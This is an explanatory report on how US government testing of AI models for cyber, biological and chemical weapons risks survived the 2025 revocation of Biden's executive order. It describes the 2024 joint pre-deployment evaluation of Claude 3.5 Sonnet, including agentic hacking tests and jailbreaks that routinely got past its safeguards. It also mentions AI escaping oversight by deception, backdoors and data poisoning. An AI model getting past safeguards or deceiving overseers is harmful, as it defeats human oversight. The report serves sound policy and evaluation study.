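# Why weapons and cyber risk testing survived the 2025 reversal of US AI policy

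## The 2023 executive order and its revocation

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It was the main federal policy on AI safety in the United States until President Donald Trump revoked all of it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it with a signature.

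Biden's order covered a wide range of risks, from biased tenant screening to AI that could help someone make a biological weapon. The new administration dropped much of that agenda over 2025, but government scientists kept testing whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. They did this work at the same institute, which was renamed in June 2025.

### What the order contained

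The order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Its security provisions turn on one definition, that of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (finding patterns in raw data that nobody has labeled). It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and it works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety. Three capabilities illustrate what that means:

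- making it much easier for people without expertise to design, produce, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks, by automating the search for software flaws and their exploitation across many kinds of target;
- escaping human control or oversight by deceiving people or concealing what the model is doing.

The words "such as by" introduce the list, so the dangers in it are examples and others could qualify. A model also meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards meant to block the dangerous uses, because the definition depends on what the model can do.

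The definition determined which companies had to report to the government. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense, and told the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from any company developing or intending to develop a model that met the definition. Companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), how they protected those weights from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

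As a stopgap, the White House applied the duty to any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The reporting provision required disclosure but no license, and it gave the government no power to stop a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The department defended the proposal on national-security grounds, and the law firm Paul, Weiss quoted a statement that it would help "bolster our national defense".

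Other security provisions assigned tasks to agencies. The Department of Homeland Security had to assess how people might misuse AI to develop CBRN weapons, with biological weapons as the priority. The Department of Energy had to build tools to test whether models produce nuclear, chemical or biological hazards. Science officials had to draw up a framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

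The rest of the order dealt largely with present harms and with how the government and the economy would adopt AI. On civil rights, Biden directed the Attorney General to report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing, the Labor Department to write guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, and the housing department to do the same for tenant screening. On workers, he ordered studies of job losses and a set of principles for employers. In the consumer chapter, he set up a health task force and encouraged independent regulators to use their existing powers against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy. He could only encourage them because the order's definition of "agency" excluded them. Under a separate privacy principle, the government would collect, use and keep personal data lawfully and securely.

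The order's heaviest direct demand on AI developers was in its security provisions. Most of the civil-rights and labor provisions required agencies to produce reports and guidance. The objection that the order burdened AI companies therefore applied more to the part about weapons and cyberattacks than to the part about discrimination.

### How a misuse evaluation works

A misuse evaluation tests how much a model could help a person do serious harm. Testers want to know the model's uplift, which is the help it gives beyond what the person could get from other available resources. They cannot have people build weapons to test this directly, so they measure substitutes, such as skill at solving laboratory problems or breaking into practice computers.

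A good example is the test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. Newer models have long since surpassed it, so the scores are out of date, but the method is easy to follow. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, and its British counterpart (UK AISI) tested the model. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the two institutes had never before shared results from parallel testing of an unreleased model.

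NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists four domains: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI, staff first ran trial versions on practice tasks and looked for faults that might hold the model back, such as a misleading prompt. After fixing these, they ran the full tests and compared the scores with those of the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, which were already on the market. That comparison is a rough proxy for uplift, because a model that can do no more than those already available adds little to what a malicious user already has.

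In many tasks the model worked as an agent, acting step by step instead of answering once. The testers' software sends the model a task description, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model writes out some reasoning and proposes an action, such as a command to run. The software runs the command inside an isolated virtual computer, adds the output to the record and sends it all back. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches its step limit.

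For biology, the American team tested the model on 1,166 questions from LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research. They avoided textbook-style tests because models already scored near expert level on those. The model could use programming tools for questions about DNA sequences and cloning, as the human experts behind the baseline had done. It scored slightly above those experts on sequences, matched them on reading tables, and scored well below them on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. None of this tested knowledge of biological weapons, as US AISI and UK AISI both state, and UK AISI did not publish its biology results. Good scores on sequence questions are therefore weak evidence that the model would be useful to a bioterrorist. The testers suggested running uplift studies, in which people attempt real laboratory tasks with a model's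 help.

The cyber tests were closer to the actual harm. Both teams used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The American team gave the model ten attempts at each of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions and reported the share it solved at least once. This measure, Pass@10, suits misuse because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked and try again. The model solved 13 challenges (32.5%), and the best rival solved 14 (35%). The model averaged 26.5% on single attempts, with a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, so the testers treated the gaps between the leading models as noise. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

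The British team wrote 32 of its 47 challenges privately, partly to reduce the risk that they were in the model's training data. The model solved 90% of the tasks rated for a technical person with no security background and 36% of those rated for an apprentice with one to three years in the field. The earlier Sonnet solved 82% and 29%. Staff also manually helped the model with tasks it had failed, to see how much help it needed. On one task, it could not write a working exploit even after they gave it the correct line of attack and a skeleton of the code.

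To test software and AI development, the American team gave the model nine machine-learning problems and scored it from 0% (no better than a simple baseline) to 100% (the best human entry). The model averaged 57%, against 48% for the best rival, though its lead over the earlier Sonnet was not statistically significant. The team included this domain because a model that cannot hack might still help someone build one that can.

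Testers also tried to get past the built-in safeguards with jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Publicly available jailbreaks worked in most cases. The British team, which added jailbreaks of its own, also got past the safeguards routinely. NIST noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems.

US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat these results as a verdict on whether the model was safe to release. They had limited time, and real users would probably find better techniques. The institutes also spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so a determined user with a bigger budget might get more out of the model.

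Neither that test nor a later joint test of OpenAI's o1 had a separate domain for discrimination, privacy or harm to workers. The o1 test covered cyber, biology, and software and AI development, according to NIST. Two tests are a small sample, but they show that the government's published testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, already leaned heavily toward security under Biden.

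### The revocation and the reasons for it

Trump had been promising for more than a year to cancel the order. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he said he would do it on "Day One" and would also ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The Republican platform of July 2024, as quoted in Time, said that Biden's order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas".

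Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order takes up one line of the list, item (ggg). Trump's stated reasons concerned diversity programs, the border and climate policy, and none was specific to AI.

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It described the old policies as barriers to innovation and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), said Biden's order had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control". At the signing, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and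 cryptocurrency, said the aim was "to make America the world capital in artificial intelligence", Axios (2025) reported.

In these statements, the administration neither objected to testing models for weapons or cyber risks nor defended it. Its complaint about "ideological bias" was aimed at the civil-rights half of Biden's order, while "burdensome requirements for companies" described the reporting duty, which belonged to the security half. From the stated reasons alone, one could have predicted that both halves would be dropped.

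In his 2025 order, Trump told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions as appropriate. The policy was to sustain American "dominance" in AI for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Because it included national security, officials could more easily justify keeping a test for bioweapons risk than guidance on algorithmic discrimination. This doesn't show that anyone designed the review to have that effect, and the wording left the reviewers a lot of discretion.

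By then, much of the work done under the old order also existed independently of it. The law firm Mintz (2025) noted that agencies had already published reports and guidance and set up councils under the order, and that its repeal had left the future of existing and pending requirements uncertain. Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation said agencies had frozen their work on Biden's AI policies as soon as Trump repealed the order. He called Trump's new order "a placeholder until the administration has a chance to develop a full strategy" (Fortune, 2025). Trump had given his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

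### The memorandum that stayed in force

A second Biden document was not on the January list. In the 2023 order, Biden had asked his staff to prepare a memorandum on AI and national security. He signed it on 24 October 2024 as NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Much of it concerns how military and intelligence agencies should adopt AI, but it also set out which agency would test private companies' models for each danger. A senior official described it as "a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute", according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

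The AI Safety Institute took the unclassified work and became the main point of contact for AI companies. Agencies that handle secrets took the classified work. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons complex, led on nuclear risk.

| Agency | Task under NSM-25 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Voluntary unclassified tests before release, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and autonomous behavior | At least two frontier models by 22 April 2025 |
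| National Security Agency | Classified tests of help with offensive cyber operations | Capability by 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration | Classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological risks | Capability by 21 February 2025, first evaluations by 22 April |
| Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations | 22 May 2025 |
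| Energy Department | Pilot project with facilities for classified chemical and biological tests | 21 July 2025 |

The civil rights requirements were weaker. The institute's unclassified tests were also to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression, but only "as appropriate", with no deadline and no minimum number of models.

Every date in the table falls after Trump's inauguration, so Biden was in effect setting tasks for whoever won the election. Before the vote, CSIS analysts noted that a new president would be in office when many of the deadlines arrived, and suggested that Trump might cancel only specific provisions of the memorandum.

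Revoking the 2023 order did not by itself end NSM-25, which was a separate directive. In Executive Order 14148, Trump had told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. On 14 March 2025, he revoked 18 more Biden actions in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, including two national security memoranda, one on the foreign-policy workforce and one on arms transfers. NSM-25 was not on the list, so the agencies' testing instructions formally remained in force until 5 June 2026, when Trump replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The omission is weak evidence that the administration valued the testing assignments, because it may simply not have got round to them.

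### Three senses of survival

When people say a risk category survived, they can mean three different things, one of which is that it survived on paper. A category may survive in one sense but not in another.

A risk is *named* when official documents list it among the dangers the government means to address. This kind of survival is the easiest to check and to provide. A risk is *tested* when someone runs models on tasks meant to measure it. A risk is *backed* when an agency has the authority to do the work, through a law, order or memorandum that assigns it, and the money and staff to carry it out.

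NSM-25 named cyber risk, chemical weapons and discrimination. Just after the revocation, two agencies had instructions to work on cyber risk, and the institutes had published test results for it. Neither of the joint tests covered chemical weapons or discrimination, though chemical weapons also had assigned agencies. A count of mentions would not show these differences.

Backing is the hardest to establish, because a president can assign a task without funding it. Congress controls the money, and the 2023 order made the Energy Department's new testing tools depend on "available appropriations". The government's authority over the companies was even weaker. The order that required them to report had been revoked, and the institute could test models under NSM-25 only if developers agreed to hand them over.

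## Which risks official documents kept and which they removed in 2025

Between March and July 2025, the Trump administration issued or rewrote four texts that set out which AI risks the government would address: an agreement with outside researchers, rules for agencies' use of AI, a statement on the testing institute's new role, and the action plan that Trump had ordered in January. The wording on cyber, biological and chemical risks remained almost identical to that of Biden's 2024 memorandum. The administration removed discrimination from the institute's list of tasks, but agencies still had to guard against it in their own use of AI.

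### The Lutnick statement and NSM-25

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sounds like a complete break with earlier policy. In it, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

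The list of tasks that follows is much closer to Biden's policy than this suggests. In NSM-25, the White House had told the institute to assess risks relating to "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy", and others as appropriate. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". His list keeps the first three risks in the same order and omits system autonomy. Both texts make the institute the "primary" government contact for AI companies and have it lead unclassified tests that companies join voluntarily. Whoever drafted the statement probably worked from the memorandum, or from a job description based on it.

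If so, the overlap is weaker evidence of a deliberate decision to keep these tests than it seems, because copying an existing list takes less conviction than writing a new one. Habit is a less likely explanation for the missing fourth term.

NSM-25 also had a more detailed list, of the capabilities that the institute had to test for before a model's release. Set beside Lutnick's statement, it comes out like this:

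- *Helping with offensive cyber operations.* Lutnick kept this, as "cybersecurity".
- *Speeding up the development of biological or chemical weapons.* He kept this too, as "biosecurity" and "chemical weapons".
- *Carrying out malicious behavior autonomously.* He did not mention it.
- *Automating the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities.* He did not mention this either.
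- *Any other risk that the institute identifies.* The words "such as" in his statement leave similar room.

Lutnick did not define "demonstrable", so it is unclear whether he meant to exclude the autonomy items. Either way, a press statement cannot amend a presidential memorandum. NSM-25 was still in force, so the institute was still formally required to test for both.

The absence of nuclear weapons from Lutnick's list is less significant, because NSM-25 made them the Energy Department's responsibility. Lutnick named that department among the agencies the institute would work with.

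Other omissions did change the emphasis. Biden's memorandum asked for testing before and after release, while Lutnick referred to "evaluations" without saying when they would happen. He dropped the civil-rights items that the memorandum had attached to the institute's tests. Biden had also wanted the institute's guidance for developers to cover "societal risks", such as people using models to harass or impersonate others. Lutnick asked for guidelines on the security of AI systems and left out the societal risks. He also didn't mention watermarking, which marks AI-made content so that people can recognize it. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had made watermarking a focus in March 2024, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

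Lutnick also gave the institute three kinds of work that NSM-25 had not:

- It would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, follow the adoption of foreign systems, and assess the state of international competition.
- It would look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. This included backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to get into a system or change its behavior.
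- It would represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Federal AI policy already reflected concern about rival states. NSM-25 has a section on protecting American AI from foreign spies and a classified annex on countering adversaries' use of AI. Lutnick's request went beyond protecting American technology, because he wanted the institute to examine foreign products that Americans might use. The work on foreign regulation also differs from the institute's other work because it involves no testing. It makes a technical body an advocate in disputes about how strictly governments should regulate the companies whose models it evaluates.

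In an opinion piece published a month later, Paulo Carvao (2025) saw the new name as marking a real shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. This fairly describes how Lutnick presented the change. It fits the list of tests less well, since the list still included three of the four risks that Biden had named for the institute.

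### Weapons and cyber risks in the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Most of it concerns deregulation, data centers, the workforce and exports. In an online index, Curl counts roughly 125 to 150 recommendations, depending on how one treats joint assignments. The plan ends with those on testing frontier models for weapons and cyber risks (page 22) and on DNA screening (page 23).

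The policy database AGORA has a copy of the full text. In AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the passage on national-security risks begins with a warning that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new dangers. The White House named cyberattacks, new kinds of security vulnerability, and CBRNE weapons, which are the CBRN group plus explosives. It then made four recommendations:

- CAISI should lead tests of frontier models for these risks, in partnership with the developers and with agencies that have the relevant expertise.
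- CAISI should also lead assessments of adversaries' AI systems, looking for backdoors and other malicious behavior.
- Federal agencies should make it a priority to recruit leading AI researchers.
- CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions should build tests for national-security risks and keep them up to date.

The second item closely repeats Lutnick's statement, including the assessments of foreign adoption and international competition. The first goes further than his statement by restoring nuclear and radiological weapons to the list and adding explosives, which were in neither the 2023 order's definition of a dangerous model nor NSM-25's testing assignments. It also puts CAISI in the lead on all these risks, but the plan only makes recommendations, so the Energy Department formally kept its lead on nuclear risk.

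On biosecurity, the White House moved from testing models to controlling materials. A person who gets a dangerous design from an AI model still has to obtain the DNA, and many laboratories order theirs from specialized companies. The plan recommends requiring every institution with federal research funding to use only suppliers that screen orders and verify customers' identities, and enforcing this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also recommends a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, so that someone turned away by one company can't go to another. The 2023 order had already called for a screening framework. Because the administration had campaigned against burdensome rules, its support for compulsory screening is stronger evidence of concern than another mention of biological weapons would be.

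Cyber risk got the most space. Besides the tests on page 22, the White House recommended a center where operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could share information about AI-related threats. It also wanted the Department of Homeland Security to advise companies on weaknesses specific to AI systems, and it asked for changes to the government's manuals for responding to cyber incidents. Much of this concerns attacks *on* AI systems, such as corrupting the data a model learns from (data poisoning), whereas Biden's definition of a dangerous model dealt with attacks carried out *with* AI. Counting every cyber reference would therefore overstate how much of the plan concerns misuse.

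The list of risks to test for does not include loss of human control, but the White House recommended research on AI control and on interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

People who had wanted the government to keep testing were relieved. In *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, Charlie Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI put the section on national-security tests first among the plan's strengths. He wrote that giving the government the staff, expertise and authority to guard against these risks "should be a bipartisan priority", and added that the plan's value would depend on how executive orders and agencies put it into practice. The plan still named the risks, but that did not show that anyone would test for them or pay for the work.

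### What the plan removed

In the plan's clearest deletion, the White House told NIST to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published this voluntary guide in 2023 to help organizations identify and reduce the risks of the AI they build or use.

The instruction does not mention discrimination, unfair bias or privacy, so NIST could carry it out in full and still advise a bank to check whether its lending model treats applicants unequally. In August 2026, more than a year after the instruction was issued, the web page for NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) cited it and listed a revised version as still in progress.

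On climate, the policy changed as well as the wording. In NSM-25, Biden had asked officials to speed up permits for AI infrastructure in a way consistent with the country's goals for managing climate risks. The 2025 plan also calls for faster permits, but partly by streamlining or reducing rules under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act.

Bias stayed in the plan with a different meaning. Biden's officials had mostly used the word to mean that a system might treat people worse because of their race, sex or age. In the plan, the White House wanted agencies to buy large language models only from developers who keep their systems "free from top-down ideological bias". Trump signed an order to that effect the same day, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that the order treats diversity, equity and inclusion and critical race theory as forms of partisan bias. The White House also used the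 plan to ask CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

The White House also sought to loosen enforcement. Biden had encouraged independent regulators to use their powers. The plan instead calls for a review of every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, began under Biden, to ensure that none rests on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". Where appropriate, the commission would also seek to change or cancel its past orders. For consumers, this could matter more than the edits to NIST's guide, because the guide is voluntary, while the FTC can bring cases against companies.

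Official documents still covered some present harms. The plan calls malicious deepfakes a risk that many Americans recognize, and cites the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law Trump had signed against sexually explicit deepfakes made without the subject's consent. Although the White House wanted "misinformation" removed from NIST's framework, the plan recommends further work on fabricated recordings and other fake evidence in court, including a possible NIST guideline for judging tools that detect forgeries.

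The plan also kept job losses as a risk, for which it mainly proposes a Labor Department research hub to track AI's effect on work and money to quickly retrain people whom AI displaces. It has no counterpart to the principles for employers that Biden had ordered. It mentions privacy briefly, in recommendations on scientific datasets and on how agencies buy AI.

### The change to NIST's partner agreement

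The first of the four texts appeared in March 2025, months before the plan. It concerned the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 companies, universities and nonprofits that help NIST develop ways to measure AI. Members sign a research agreement that states what they will contribute.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) set out the original terms, inviting organizations with expertise in one or more of 17 areas, including AI safety, responsible AI, AI fairness, economic analysis and red-teaming. NIST also wanted the consortium to work on authenticating digital content and on how people make sense of AI in different settings.

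In early March 2025, NIST sent members an updated agreement that removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), which draws on a report in Wired. Genevieve Smith, who directs a responsible-AI program at the University of California, Berkeley, writes that the new agreement also asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", a phrase that echoes Trump's January order. The earlier agreement had strongly encouraged work on discriminatory behavior in AI models related to gender, race, age or economic inequality, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*.

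The two accounts differ on how far the change went. Biometric Update reported that NIST had told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives, which sounds like a ban. Smith described three entries being deleted from a list of skills. Her account fits the 2023 notice better, because the notice's list of expertise includes all three terms.

Smith objected that NIST was treating a measurable fault as a political opinion. She and her colleagues had tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. When users wrote in varieties other than standard American or British English, its replies were 9% worse for comprehension and 25% worse for demeaning content. If a public agency used such a chatbot with benefits applicants, some would get worse service because of how they write. Such a test is no more ideological than a test of whether a model can find software flaws, and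 the results are evidence that fairness research can be just as concrete.

NIST deleted both "safety" and "fairness" from the agreement at the same time. Officials kept the weapons and cyber tests under the heading of security, but dropped the older vocabulary of AI safety along with the work on discrimination.

The membership page that NIST updated in October 2026 lists 11 areas of expertise, down from 17. Besides the three terms deleted in March 2025, it no longer includes trustworthy AI, red-teaming, human-AI teaming or socio-technical methods, which study AI together with the people and institutions around it. The one new entry is security vulnerabilities. Elsewhere on the list, NIST has replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence". The two lists don't show when or why NIST made each of the later deletions. But red-teaming is a standard method in security work, so its removal suggests that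 not all of them were about ideology.

Even so, some of the old subjects came back under other names. In May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and announced six task groups. One would restart earlier work on chemical and biological security. Another, with "Bias Effects" in its title, would look for solutions to misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning in language models, so that intelligence analysts can use these models with confidence. NIST could work on misinformation once it was treated as a reliability problem for a national-security user.

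The agreement governs what outside partners contribute, so it is limited evidence about the government's own tests. NIST could delete "AI fairness" from it without changing any evaluation of a frontier model.

### Rules for the government's own use of AI

The strongest evidence that official documents still addressed present harms comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and run their programs. On 3 April 2025, it replaced Biden's memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-24-10, with M-25-21. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covered purchasing. The White House (2025) presented the pair as a way to fix "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

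The new rules still contain substantial protections, which depend on whether an AI system counts as "high-impact". AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. OMB presumes that a long list of uses meets this definition, including facial recognition in policing, decisions about sentencing and parole, medical diagnosis, federal hiring and access to public housing. An agency that disagrees about a particular system has to explain why in writing.

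A federal agency that wants to use software to help decide who may live in public housing must first test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the quality of the data, including any information about groups protected by anti-discrimination law, and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. It must also describe how the agency plans to reduce expected harms "such as unlawful discrimination". Someone in the agency who did not work on the software reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Once the software is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it, and give applicants access to human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. If the software does not meet these requirements by the deadline, the agency must stop using it.

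An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. Small, time-limited pilot projects are exempt under certain conditions. The rules do not apply to AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compared Biden's memoranda with the new ones in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) and found the continuity "more striking than the change". According to the paper, OMB merged two of Biden's categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into one and kept the testing, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight. The new rules are stricter in some respects. Agencies must now publish information about the waivers they grant, and vendors may not train commercial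 models on non-public government data without explicit consent.

Brookings also found that OMB had removed two uses from the sensitive list, one concerning election infrastructure and the other the copying of a person's likeness without consent. The new memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to comply, whereas Biden's rules had required compliance by 1 December 2024. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that the memorandum contained elements similar to Biden's guidance in a "more flexible, agency-driven model". Under that model, much depends on whether each agency takes its duties seriously.

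The Action Plan described the change differently, crediting OMB with "reducing onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration". The text of M-25-21 supports Brookings's description more than the Action Plan's, at least on discrimination and privacy. OMB lists AI outputs that discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic as a source of risk. The administration would have had little reason to keep that line if it were trying to erase the subject of discrimination from federal policy.

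These rules apply only to the government's own systems. Unlike Biden's 2023 order, M-25-21 does nothing for someone rejected by a private landlord's software. The rules still have more force than the weapons and cyber tests, because an agency must assess its high-impact AI and shut down any system that fails to comply, while an AI company could decline to let CAISI test its model for help with biological weapons. In 2025, frontier model testing no longer covered discrimination, but binding federal rules still did, and no such rules covered misuse of frontier models.

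### The documents compared

The table shows which documents named each risk, regardless of whether anyone tested for it. M-25-21 covers only agencies' own use of AI, so it does not deal with outsiders who might use a model to build weapons or break into computers.

| Risk | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | NSM-25, October 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 | Lutnick statement, June 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
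|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Out of scope | Named | Named |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named | Out of scope | Named | Named, with DNA screening |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named | Named, led by the Energy Department | Out of scope | Not named | Named, with explosives added |
| Loss of human control | Named | Named, as autonomy and autonomous malicious behavior | Out of scope | Not named | Research on AI control, but not on the list of risks to test |
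| Automated development of dangerous models | Companies to report tests of self-replication | Named | Out of scope | Not named | Not named |
| Backdoors in adversaries' AI systems | No task for the institute | No task for the institute | Out of scope | Named | Named |
| Discrimination | Named | Tests "as appropriate" | Binding duties for agencies | Not named | Not named; diversity references to go from NIST's framework |
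| Privacy violations | Named | Tests "as appropriate" | Binding duties for agencies | Not named | Mentioned in passing |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | Named | Guidance on impersonation, research on synthetic media | Misleading outputs listed as a source of risk | Foreign influence only | Misinformation references to go; action on deepfakes |
| Harm to workers | Named | No testing task | Covers AI in federal hiring and firing | Not named | Studies and retraining |

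## How the government's testing institute carried the work on

For commercial models, the tests that these documents called for were mainly the job of the institute that the Biden administration had set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. After Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, it stayed in the same agency, kept its agreements with AI companies and went on testing their models. In 2026 it lost two directors in about three months and stopped publishing most of its results, while other offices took over decisions that its tests might have informed.

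### A home at the standards agency

NIST (2025) announced in slides from June that the renamed center would "continue to operate within NIST". Staying there probably helped it. NIST works on measurement and standards and does not regulate companies, so officials who had promised to free AI developers from burdensome rules had little to gain by closing the center. NIST's role in AI also did not originate with Biden. In a January 2021 law, Congress told NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a hearing.

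No law authorized the institute itself. The House Science Committee approved a bill in 2024 to authorize a similar center, but by July 2026 Congress had still not written the institute's responsibilities into law, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis by the AI news site Transformer. Lutnick could therefore rename the institute and change its priorities in a press statement. He could probably have closed it almost as easily, so its survival in 2025 was a choice, even if only to leave it alone.

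Some people doubt that the institute belongs in the Commerce Department, whose mission to promote economic growth could conflict with the institute's interest in safety. Some lawmakers have considered moving the institute to the Energy, State or Defense departments, two people familiar with the talks told Transformer.

### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI signed their testing agreements in August 2024, and the institute later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the number of developers with announced agreements to five.

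NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the arrangement works. Developers let the institute test models before release, and it may test them again afterward. They often supply a version with some or all safeguards removed. If a model refuses to answer a question about nerve agents, the tester learns that the safeguard worked but not how much information the model could provide. Someone who later found a jailbreak would get past the refusal, so the tester needs a version without safeguards to measure the worst case, and companies don't normally give one to outsiders.

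In return for access, the company gets findings it can use to fix its product and a single office to deal with. Some of the testers may come from other agencies. This is useful to a developer because private companies lack both national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage such risks, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The government gets an early look at what new models can do and a better sense of how American developers compare with foreign ones.

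All of this is voluntary. The institute cannot make a company sign, hand over a particular model, fix a flaw or delay a release. Transformer pointed out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. CNAS warned in November 2025 that voluntary information-sharing already faced hurdles and would probably be insufficient as companies had more to lose by being open. It wanted officials to plan for mandatory testing in case that happened. Six months later, three more large developers signed, so companies had not yet begun to pull back, at least formally.

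The work NIST described in September 2025 was mostly about protecting AI systems from attack. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that the institute worked with both companies to find security problems in their advanced systems. The companies then published accounts of the improvements they had made. The institute did this work with its British counterpart, its partner in the 2024 tests.

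NIST presented the project as an assignment from Trump's Action Plan, which was then two months old. But it also said the institute had been helping American developers in this area "for the last year", so the work dates back to about September 2024, when Biden was president and the institute still had its old name. This is good evidence that the cyber work continued, but it is little evidence about weapons testing, because finding flaws in a company's system is a different job from measuring whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

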